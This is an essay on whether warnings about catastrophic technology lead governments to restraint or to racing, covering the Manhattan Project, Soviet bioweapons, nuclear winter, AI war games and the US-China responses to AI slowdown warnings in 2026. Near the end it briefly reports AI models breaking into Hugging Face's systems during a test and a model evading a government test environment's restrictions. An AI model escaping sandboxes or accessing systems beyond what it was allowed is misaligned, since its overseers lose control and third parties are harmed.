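According to Emery and colleagues, Teller privately urged the government to delay development so that physicists could do more calculations and tests. Hans Bethe soon worked out that the air would lose heat too quickly for the reaction to sustain itself, and the project continued. Emery and colleagues write that Teller and others remained worried until after the first test, in July 1945. They attribute the decision to continue partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. That uncertainty might explain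 the pace in 1942, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

The scientists later disagreed about how they had handled the risk. Arthur Compton, who oversaw much of the early research, recalled that they would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Bethe denied that anyone had used such a figure and said that the disaster had never been possible. The median AI researcher's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI is 10%, more than 30,000 times the limit Compton recalled.

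The physicists went ahead because they had calculated that the danger was negligible, so this story doesn't quite prove, as people sometimes claim, that governments will risk the whole world to win a race. Nobody learned what Roosevelt would have done if Bethe had put the risk at 10%.

A similar fear reached Hitler. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't say for certain whether a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was not pleased to hear that one might turn the earth into a glowing star. The warning may have made Hitler less interested in the bomb, but the time and resources needed to build one were reason enough to reject it. Speer was also writing more than twenty years later and had a reputation to repair.

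### Biological weapons and the renunciation Moscow didn't trust

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. He said such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could cause global epidemics. Few precedents are closer to what campaigners want governments to do about AI.

But Nixon had other reasons. His officials thought biological weapons had little military use, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had advised the administration that pioneering these weapons would mostly give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten America. Nixon could act on the danger because he didn't think he was giving up much power.

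By contrast, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). A few months later they signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities and could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war. The Americans and Soviets had dropped the on-site inspections included in a British draft of the treaty.

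One explanation is that Moscow took Nixon's renunciation for a trick. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, considers this distrust an important factor. American officials let the domestic and foreign press watch them destroy the weapons, and in August 1972 they showed the Soviet health minister around former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research institutes. He complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet weapons scientists later recalled compulsory briefings at which the KGB told them that the Americans were still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same.

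Senior intelligence officers probably knew that the American programme had really ended. Zilinskas thinks they would have seen reports of this but wouldn't necessarily have passed them on to the people making decisions. So accurate information about a rival has to reach the officials who want restraint, not just someone in their government.

Zilinskas gives more weight to two men who had their own reasons for wanting a bigger programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind and apparently decided that the quickest way to get money for genetic engineering was to promote it as a weapon. People credit him with saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs but that one weapon would bring full support, though Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine. General Yefim Smirnov ran the existing biological weapons programme and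 needed to save it from critics in the defence ministry, who thought that it was achieving little and that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary.

Nixon's decision may have strengthened these critics' case, because the Americans had reached a similar conclusion about the weapons' usefulness. According to Zilinskas, Smirnov probably answered that the Americans had lied and had moved their research to companies and universities. Without inspections, the critics would have found this very difficult to disprove, so they may have had too little evidence to win the argument.

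Smirnov could also point to American publications. In 1970 a doctor speculated in an American military journal about "ethnic weapons" engineered to harm only some populations. Zilinskas notes that in the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have signalled official approval, so Soviet officers could easily have mistaken the doctor's speculation for American policy. A Chinese official could make the same mistake about an American professor's essay on military superintelligence.

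The American government had added to the confusion after Nixon's announcement, when the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a secret American programme still existed. They stopped in mid-1971, after the White House and CIA found out. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggesting that this deception may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. But Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He based this on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, and the Soviet documents from 1986 to 1992 that he had seen never mention the deception. Both judgments could be right, since the deception might have influenced which weapons the Soviets made without causing them to violate the treaty.

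The records from the time of the decision are still secret, and the scientists who have talked about it didn't have clearance to know how their leaders reached it. They describe a Soviet government acting on two claims, that genetic engineering was powerful and that the Americans were ahead. The general staff's fear of China and its habit of copying American technology also encouraged the decision.

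Soviet leaders knew that biological weapons could harm their own people. In 1937 a researcher named Abram Berlin accidentally infected himself with plague at a military institute outside Moscow. He then travelled into the city and infected two others, and all three died. The Kremlin responded by moving the institute to an island. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the programme continued.

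The danger may have influenced which weapons the Soviets would have used. Many former weapons scientists thought the target would be China, which shares a long border with Russia. Zilinskas reasons that the Soviets would have avoided using smallpox there, because it could spread to other countries, and would have preferred something less contagious, such as Marburg virus. People who build a dangerous weapon can often keep it at a distance or choose a version that is less likely to harm their own side. AI developers can try to do the same by isolating their systems, but an AI system, unlike a virus, might work out how to escape.

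### How al-Qaeda learned from its enemies

In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the head of al-Qaeda, wrote to the group's military chief about chemical and biological weapons. He admitted that they had overlooked these weapons until "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make. A journalist found the message on a computer he bought in Kabul in 2001. The message is an unusually clear example of an attention hazard because a would-be user explains in his own words how a warning gave him the idea.

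*Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, suggests that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of this was reportedly found in Afghanistan. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

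Al-Zawahiri may have exaggerated how much he owed to his enemies. Al-Qaeda had set up a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and in 1998 Osama bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty. American warnings might have directed an existing interest in these weapons towards germs.

The programme's first budget was only $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist couldn't obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and his successor had to abandon the laboratory in Kandahar when the United States and its allies invaded in 2001. Aum Shinrikyo had much more money and had also failed, spreading a harmless vaccine strain from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993. Al-Zawahiri had been attracted by warnings that these weapons were easy to make, and those warnings were wrong. By stressing the difficulty, experts could have described the danger just as honestly and made the weapons less tempting.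 People who warn about superintelligence face a similar choice when they describe how close today's methods are to producing it.

However, a terrorist group is a poor model for a government. Al-Qaeda wanted mass death, so warnings about how terrible anthrax was were also evidence that it would serve the group's purpose.

### Nuclear winter

In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three other American scientists published calculations of how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate. They found that a war of several thousand megatons could block out most sunlight and cool continents to between −15 and −25°C. Attacks on cities with as little as 100 megatons might cause months of freezing weather. A country that launched a first strike could therefore starve even if no one retaliated.

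Both governments therefore heard that winning wouldn't save them, and a warning about losing control of AI implies the same. Sagan argued that they should cut their arsenals to a size too small to cause such a disaster. He put the threshold at roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads, at a time when the two countries together had about 60,000.

President Reagan mentioned scientists' fears of a nuclear winter in a 1985 interview as a reason to think nobody could win a nuclear war. But a month later the Pentagon told Congress that the findings, which it considered very uncertain, supported its existing policies, including modernizing nuclear weapons and developing missile defences. It reasoned that if nuclear war would be worse than people had thought, deterring it and shooting down warheads were all the more important. Officials acknowledged the danger and used it to justify what they already wanted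 to do, as in the argument for getting ahead in AI.

By 1986 two American climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, had used a better model and found that the cooling after a nuclear war would be much milder than first predicted, a result nicknamed "nuclear autumn". This cooling could still have ruined harvests, but the finding made it easier for sceptics to dismiss the original warning.

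Soviet scientists ran their own climate model in 1983 and also found severe cooling. Some Westerners suspected propaganda, and a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000 claimed that the KGB had promoted the idea to turn people against American missiles in Europe. But the Americans had done their own calculations and didn't have to rely on Soviet results, which is the advantage of publishing evidence that a rival can check.

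Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, said in an interview in 2000 that the models had been "a great stimulus" to act. He signed a treaty with Reagan in 1987 that eliminated about 2,700 missiles, and in 1991 a second treaty limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads. Gorbachev was one of the two leaders who signed each treaty, so his account deserves some weight.

It is still hard to say how much the warning contributed. Gorbachev was dealing with a failing economy and, from 1986, the aftermath of the Chernobyl accident, and Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years. Even the limits of 1991 were far above Sagan's threshold, so leaders who mainly wanted to prevent nuclear winter would have had to go much further. The warning probably gave leaders who already wanted reductions another reason to pursue them. The scientists who issued it had hoped for more, but it doesn't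 seem to have drawn anyone into a race, perhaps because both countries already had all the bombs they could use.

### What players do when they know the danger

Games offer a rough way to study what governments will do about superintelligence, which archives can't show. However, the players have nothing real to lose. Between September 2020 and July 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, which they describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

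Four teams usually play the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, every team chooses its policies and divides its AI research among projects. Teams can keep some of these choices secret. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, whether it is safe depends partly on a roll of the dice, and earlier safety research improves the odds.

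Most players knew a lot about the danger. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. The organisers offered teams an explicit chance to delay deployment in almost every game, but no team delayed because of an immediate safety concern.

Before that point, at least one team in almost every game argued for safety, and the companies spent much of their time persuading governments to take it seriously. In private, the same companies often put their research into capabilities and left safety until the end. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one team usually tried to cheat.

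Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that games frequently went well when players stopped before reaching the most advanced AI and used the time to check that it was safe. This fits the models in which restraint is easier early in the race. Negotiations that started in the last stages usually failed, because the teams had too little time to agree on terms or build trust.

The end of the game may exaggerate the problem, because a team that cheats on the last turn knows that nobody can punish it afterwards. A real government wouldn't know which turn was the last. Teams also had their own conditions for winning, so a team could lose the game by holding back, but its members' children were never in danger. On the other hand, real leaders would be under much more pressure than the students and analysts who played.

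Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same turn. Each then rolled separately for safety, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending. If each system has a 15% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 28% with two systems and 39% with three. If real AI development works this way, a government that holds back alone still reduces the risk, because there is one fewer system that could be unsafe. Models in which only the first system matters omit this benefit.

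In quite a few games, the side that was about to lose attacked the leader's project. This made the organisers much more worried about war. They also came to think that a good outcome often requires guarantees that every state will keep its independence, even if its rival wins the race. Such a guarantee reduces the winner's advantage if the loser believes it.

Players who represented China were usually at least as careful about safety as those who represented the United States. This is weak evidence of how the Chinese government would behave, because the players were mostly Western and the organisers noticed that they were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. About half of the games took place in Britain, and most of the rest took place in the United States, elsewhere in Europe or online. The games are more plausible as evidence that a change of American government can easily upset an agreement.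 When a Republican president replaced a Democrat, the teams usually lost trust in each other and the game tended to end badly, although the players and organisers brought their own political views to the games.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The three organisers had helped design the game, decided how players' actions turned out, and later summarized the results largely from memory. They had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. They had also designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. The study excludes games that used a new menu of AI governance policies, introduced in 2023, so it can't show whether better policy options make players slow down.

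Above all, the games had no comparison group, because the organisers never gave a warning to some teams and withheld it from others. Players became better informed over the four years, and the organisers noticed that informed players spent more time on the difficult problems of racing and coordination. The games are good evidence that knowing about the danger isn't enough to make people stop at the last moment, but they can't show whether that knowledge makes people race more or less than they otherwise would.

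### Surveys and experiments

A survey experiment can make that comparison by randomly assigning people to read different messages. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe became more worried about one, but not less worried about harms that AI was already causing. However, these experiments weren't about competition with China, and people can be more worried and still want their country to win.

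The laboratory experiments on falling behind in a race and on signalling good intentions didn't test the effect of warnings, nor did the poll on whether AI is advancing too quickly.

None of this research isolates the effect of a loss-of-control warning on officials who make decisions about AI. To do that, researchers could give two groups of officials the same briefing on a rival's progress and add evidence about loss of control to only one. Each group would then decide how much to spend, which safety tests to require and what to offer the rival. The result might well depend on the order of the briefing, since officials who hear about the rival first could interpret everything afterwards as part of a race. Even a good experiment would measure choices that have no real consequences for the officials, but it would be much better evidence than a guess about how a minister will react.

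### Why AI may be different

Einstein, Cohen and Ovchinnikov all drew attention to weapons that would mainly hurt somebody else. Those weapons were useful because of the harm they could do, so more frightening descriptions also made them more attractive. Uncontrolled AI would harm its developer too, and no government has a use for it. These cases are evidence of what happens when officials hear only that AI is "dangerous" and assume it is dangerous in the way a bomb is. They are much weaker evidence against warnings that make clear AI would also harm whoever builds it.

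Teller's fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere is a better comparison, as is nuclear winter, because both dangers threatened everybody. But Bethe could largely settle Teller's question with a calculation, and nobody can do such a calculation for superintelligence, so experts still disagree widely about the risk.

States would also give up more by restraining AI than they did by renouncing germ weapons. Nixon could renounce germ weapons because he had nuclear ones, but nothing would replace superintelligence if it is as decisive as its advocates believe. Companies and consumers already use AI every day and want better versions of it, whereas ordinary businesses did not depend on germ weapons.

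These cases are also all famous, which makes them a biased sample. A programme that a warning prevented may have left only a rejected proposal in an archive, and historians are far more likely to study the Manhattan Project than a weapon that a ministry considered and decided was too dangerous to build.

Nuclear winter also differs from AI in that the danger comes from using the weapons, so a government could accept the science completely and still keep thousands of warheads without firing them. With superintelligence, the danger might begin as soon as developers train it or switch it on. A government that believed this couldn't keep one in reserve as a deterrent and would have to decide not to build it, while its rival might still be building one.

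## The warnings of autumn 2026 and what governments did

The autumn of 2026 is the closest thing so far to a direct test. In September, several prominent people in the American AI industry warned within days of each other that AI was advancing faster than anyone could make it safe. Officials in Washington and Beijing heard the warnings at the same time and responded publicly, and the two presidents met twice in the following ten weeks. But there was no comparison group, and much else was happening between the two countries.

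By December the two governments were talking more about the danger, but neither had promised to slow down. They would probably have held most of these talks even without the warnings.

### What the warnings claimed

On July 28, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies signed a letter arguing that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow down later, but weren't yet asking anyone to do so. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%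 but judged current models low-risk.

On September 12 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He had long argued that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, but he now wrote that investing in safety wasn't enough and that developers also had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". This proposal is close to what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. In *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Gibson (2026) reports that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, replied that "Dario is right", and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering a slowdown.

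Amodei also asked the American government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres in other countries, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He wanted stronger measures against distillation too, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a rival's model. He expected these steps to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period when he thought AI would matter most in geopolitics. Yet he accepted that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes these passages and counts twelve mentions of China.

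The essay therefore contains all five claims a warning can include: that AI is dangerous, that it is powerful, that it is advancing very fast, that America is ahead, and that more time would help. Amodei wanted the United States to slow down but also to have a larger lead. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

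### Beijing's answer

China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote on September 13 that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. He called for much stronger AI security. Anthropic had announced Mythos in April, so Chen may have written this without the essay in mind. But his article shows that a security official can read an American company's account of a dangerous model as evidence of a threat to China. Such an official has to consider what the model could do to Chinese networks, whether or not its developers can control it.

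Two Chinese ministries responded directly to Amodei. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called his essay further proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI". On September 14 a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). The newspaper had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial.

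In their replies, Chinese officials and state media mostly disputed Amodei's motives and his plan for China, though these could easily be mistaken for denials of the danger. Guo was answering a question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. China's own safety framework describes AI competing with humans for control, and the editorial argued that excluding China from AI innovation would itself increase the "risks of loss of control".

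The Chinese analysts interviewed by state media did the same. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with cheaper Chinese models and that the proposed restrictions would hurt their developers. Liu Dian of Fudan University expected audits and safety tests to slow newer companies more than the leaders, who could easily afford them.

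Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robotics and AI at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, argued that AI companies gain by describing their technology as more powerful and dangerous than it is. In his view, a company whose product might decide the future of civilization starts to look like "strategic infrastructure", so governments treat it as more important and investors value it more highly. If he is right, a warning can make AI seem worth racing for even to people who don't believe the warning. However, Liu also said that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

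State media choose whom to quote, so these interviews are better evidence of what Beijing wanted to say than of what its leaders believed. But people outside China voiced similar suspicions. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "a regulatory capture", and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that it would concentrate power in Anthropic.

Amodei had given the sceptics some reasons to doubt him. According to Global Times, his essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic was planning to raise $100 billion by selling shares to the public, at a valuation of around $2 trillion. The newspaper also cited the Wall Street Journal's observation that Anthropic hadn't slowed its own work. Amodei did ask for outside auditors, who would have burdened Anthropic too, but asking for them was a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down. A company that wasn't afraid could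 have published the same essay, so the essay was weak evidence that Anthropic was afraid.

The commerce ministry had also treated one executive's personal essay as American policy, on a day when the American president was rejecting the essay's main proposal. Chinese military researchers had similarly seen AlphaGo as an extension of American state power. These reactions suggest that a company can't easily warn a rival government without seeming to speak for its own government.

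Coxon's warning is a useful comparison because he had left the industry and had no product to protect. The Straits Times reported that the Anthropic researchers' warnings drew attention in China, where officials were already preparing for some of the same risks, while the ministries' angry replies were about Amodei. This fits the idea that demands for an American lead discredited his warning, but doesn't prove it, because a chief executive with two famous rivals behind him would have attracted more official attention whatever he wrote.

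### What chip controls do to a pause

Beijing had a reason to dislike the essay even if it fully accepted the warning about the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the further behind a state is, the more afraid it must be before it will keep to a joint pause. Suppose the United States would win 73% of the time if both countries paused, and permanent chip controls would raise this to 88%, with the other values the same as before. The last column gives China's joint-pause threshold for C, the cost of lost control.

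| American chip controls | China's chance of winning if both pause | China's chance if it races alone | China pauses if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 62% | 2.8 |
| Permanent | 12% | 38% | 3.6 |
| Only if China races | 27% | 38% | 0.9 |

Permanent controls make a joint pause harder for China to accept because they reduce what it could gain by cooperating proportionally more than what it could gain by cheating. Controls that the United States imposes only if China breaks the pause make it easier to accept, because China keeps its chance of winning by cooperating but loses much of the benefit of cheating.

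Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, recommends something similar. Salib argues that China won't accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to use the threat of throttling China's access to chips to get a mutual one. For this to work, China has to believe that cooperating would prevent or end the controls. It also has to expect the controls to hurt it quickly, since a country that has already bought the chips it needs won't care much about losing access to more. In the essay, by contrast, Amodei hoped the controls would widen the American lead whether or not China cooperated.

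### Washington's answer

According to The Straits Times, President Trump said on September 14 that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, and that he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins". He was describing a race that gives the winner a very large advantage, and he gave no sign of thinking that the winner might lose control of the AI. A government with those beliefs will race in almost any of the models.

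The warning seems to have failed to persuade Trump rather than backfired, although his answer is sometimes taken as an example of backfiring. The White House had announced in 2025 that it wanted to win a race for dominance in AI, so he didn't need Amodei to tell him that AI was worth competing for. He also wasn't making Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead, which depends on believing that controlling AI is hard and that the United States would use the extra time to solve the problem.

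Some members of Congress were more receptive to the researchers' warnings and called for new rules. Trump later became a little more accommodating. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. That condition would rule out most slowdowns that China didn't join.

### A dialogue and a channel for incidents

Eight days after Amodei's essay, the two governments discussed AI during trade negotiations in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. President Xi then visited Washington for a three-day summit with Trump. Afterwards, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of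 AI, with the next meeting by November. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other.

The channel could still be useful. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company, officials in Washington would have to decide quickly whether China had attacked them or lost control of the agent. A prompt message from Beijing might prevent a dangerous mistake, though the Americans would have to believe it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But a country can warn its rival about accidents and keep racing, just as the United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they installed a hotline.

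The channel might eventually help with a pause. If both governments report serious failures, each would learn that the other has seen the danger in its own systems, a step towards common knowledge. But this depends on honest reporting, and a government that has just lost control of an advanced model may not want its rival to know that it had such a model.

The White House said that at the same summit the two sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Chinese reports haven't used the term consistently. In its account of the presidents' next meeting, the state news agency Xinhua had Xi talking about "artificial intelligence" and Trump about "super intelligence" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Campaigners want governments to prohibit superintelligence, by which they mean a technology nobody has built yet.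 A prohibition will be hard to negotiate if one of the governments also uses the word for existing AI, such as chatbots.

### Both governments tighten their grip

In October each government acted to strengthen its own position. On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force," a task force under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the White House saw AI largely as a national security matter, which could mean more attention to dangerous models, China, or both.

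On October 16 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. According to an October report by AsiaOne, the commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Technology that developers had already made public would be exempt. The draft would restrict exports but would not limit how powerful Chinese developers may make their AI. A government that saw AI mainly as a valuable asset would write rules like these, but so might one worried about terrorists using it.

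Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the American position on November 10, before travelling to China. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that neither country should have illusions about their differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue came with no commitment to slow development.

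It is also unclear whether the dialogue met on schedule. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due, and nobody had announced who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may have counted that meeting as part of it.

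On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Two months earlier, Amodei had asked for action against this kind of remote access.

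### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Accounts of the meeting on November 19 differ. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI shouldn't launch major military action by itself. According to Xinhua, Xi called on both countries to coordinate against security risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control", while Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Xinhua didn't mention any agreement on military AI.

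BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, reporting that the presidents had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent used this phrase, so it may be a loose description of what Bessent announced. BigGo Finance also reported that Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on advanced technology from the leaders' talks that day, which included President Putin.

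Even as Bessent describes it, the agreement covers only part of the problem. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the new agreement extends that principle to all major military operations. It would stop a general from handing such decisions to a machine, but not a company from training a model that escapes from its laboratory. Such a model can become dangerous without anyone giving it a weapon.

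Bessent told CNBC that competition between the two countries wouldn't affect the agreement. In the same interview he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. This is a version of the argument for a lead, but Bessent was worried about a rival misusing AI. More time for alignment research would do little about that, so he had no reason to want the United States to stop once it was far enough ahead.

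On the day of the summit Trump also told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) rightly contrasts this with Xi's call for coordination, but Xi didn't offer to limit Chinese development either.

### A proposal from Britain

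The most direct endorsement of the warnings came from a third country, Britain. On November 30 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

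This is roughly how campaigners hope a government will respond. But Britain has little chance of building superintelligence first, so it would give up much less by slowing down than the United States or China would. Nixon similarly gave up little when he renounced biological weapons. Britain could still help by suggesting terms that neither Washington nor Beijing wants to propose first. A rule about disclosing incidents would also force the two rivals to agree on what counts as an incident.

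### What else could explain the responses

The AI talks were under way before September. AI safety was on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. That month analysts at Fudan University (2026) wrote that the visit had helped bring AI into a more practical framework for dialogue between the two countries. At dinner on May 14, Trump invited Xi to the White House on September 24, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026). When Amodei published his essay twelve days before the summit, the presidents had set the date four months earlier and officials were already planning to discuss the safety of frontier AI.

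Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the summit had a 70% chance of producing an incident channel without the warnings and a 90% chance with them. In 100 such autumns with warnings, the channel would appear 90 times, but 70 of those channels would have appeared anyway. The warnings would have made the difference in only 20 of the 90 cases, about 22%. Someone who thinks the channel was unlikely before September would give the warnings more credit.

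AI systems had also recently got out of their developers' control. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a test of their hacking abilities. People discovered only afterwards that models OpenAI was training had been able to access what amounted to a shared message board for months, according to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. In August, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. Within a few weeks, the American and Chinese governments had each seen a model from their own country evade controls.

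These incidents explain the new channel at least as well as an essay does, since the channel is meant for incidents. They are also easier to believe than the essay. Chinese officials could suspect Amodei of wanting to sell shares, but Hugging Face was the victim of the July break-in and had no obvious reason to invent it. The company used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

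However, the effects of the incidents and the warnings are hard to separate. Many people in the industry grew more alarmed as they learned about the July break-in, which probably made them more willing to speak out, and their warnings then kept the subject in the news. If the incidents moved the two governments, publicity still helped, but the evidence persuaded them more than the predictions about extinction did.

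Trade gave both governments another reason to seem cooperative. Bessent led both the trade negotiations and the preparations for the incident channel. CSIS thought in May that Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce and forestall new tariffs and export controls. The truce now runs until January 10, 2027. China gives up very little by agreeing to talk about AI safety, and doing so gives the Americans one more reason to keep the relationship calm.

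Trump needed results too, because the Republicans had just lost badly in the midterm elections. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), expected a deal on farm goods to help Trump politically, especially in agricultural states. Chen considered AI and chips much more contentious than farming and thought both sides might start with something easy. A vague agreement about AI would be easier than a limit on training runs.

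The chip controls also have several possible causes. They closely match Amodei's requests, but Washington had been accusing China of taking American technology long before his essay. By mid-May a White House memo had alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In November the head of Nvidia, which designs the chips in question, resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, and this put more pressure on the administration to look tough. Officials could well have tightened the rules without Amodei's essay, though it may have given them a safety argument for a policy they already favoured.

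### Did anyone slow down?

The clearest sign of restraint came from a company. Gibson reports that OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model in early September to strengthen its safeguards and make sure it met a cybersecurity threshold. The delay can't have lasted long, because by September 18 Global Times described the model as released. Postponing a release doesn't by itself slow the training of the next model, but it does mean more safety work before the public gets access, which was one of the things Amodei wanted.

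Anthropic was, however, also committing to buy large amounts of computing power. Its commitments listed by Global Times included $35 billion to Lambda, $45 billion to Nscale and more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years, which total at least $180 billion. Anthropic was also paying SpaceX about $15 billion a year. A company can use computing power to serve customers or study safety, so these contracts don't prove that Anthropic intended to build stronger models as fast as possible. But they would allow it to do so, and a rival government can see the contracts more easily than it can see Anthropic's intentions.

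In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for AI legislation and describes voluntary steps by Anthropic. A law would make a slowdown much more credible to other companies because it would bind all of them. The American government would still have to decide what to do about China.

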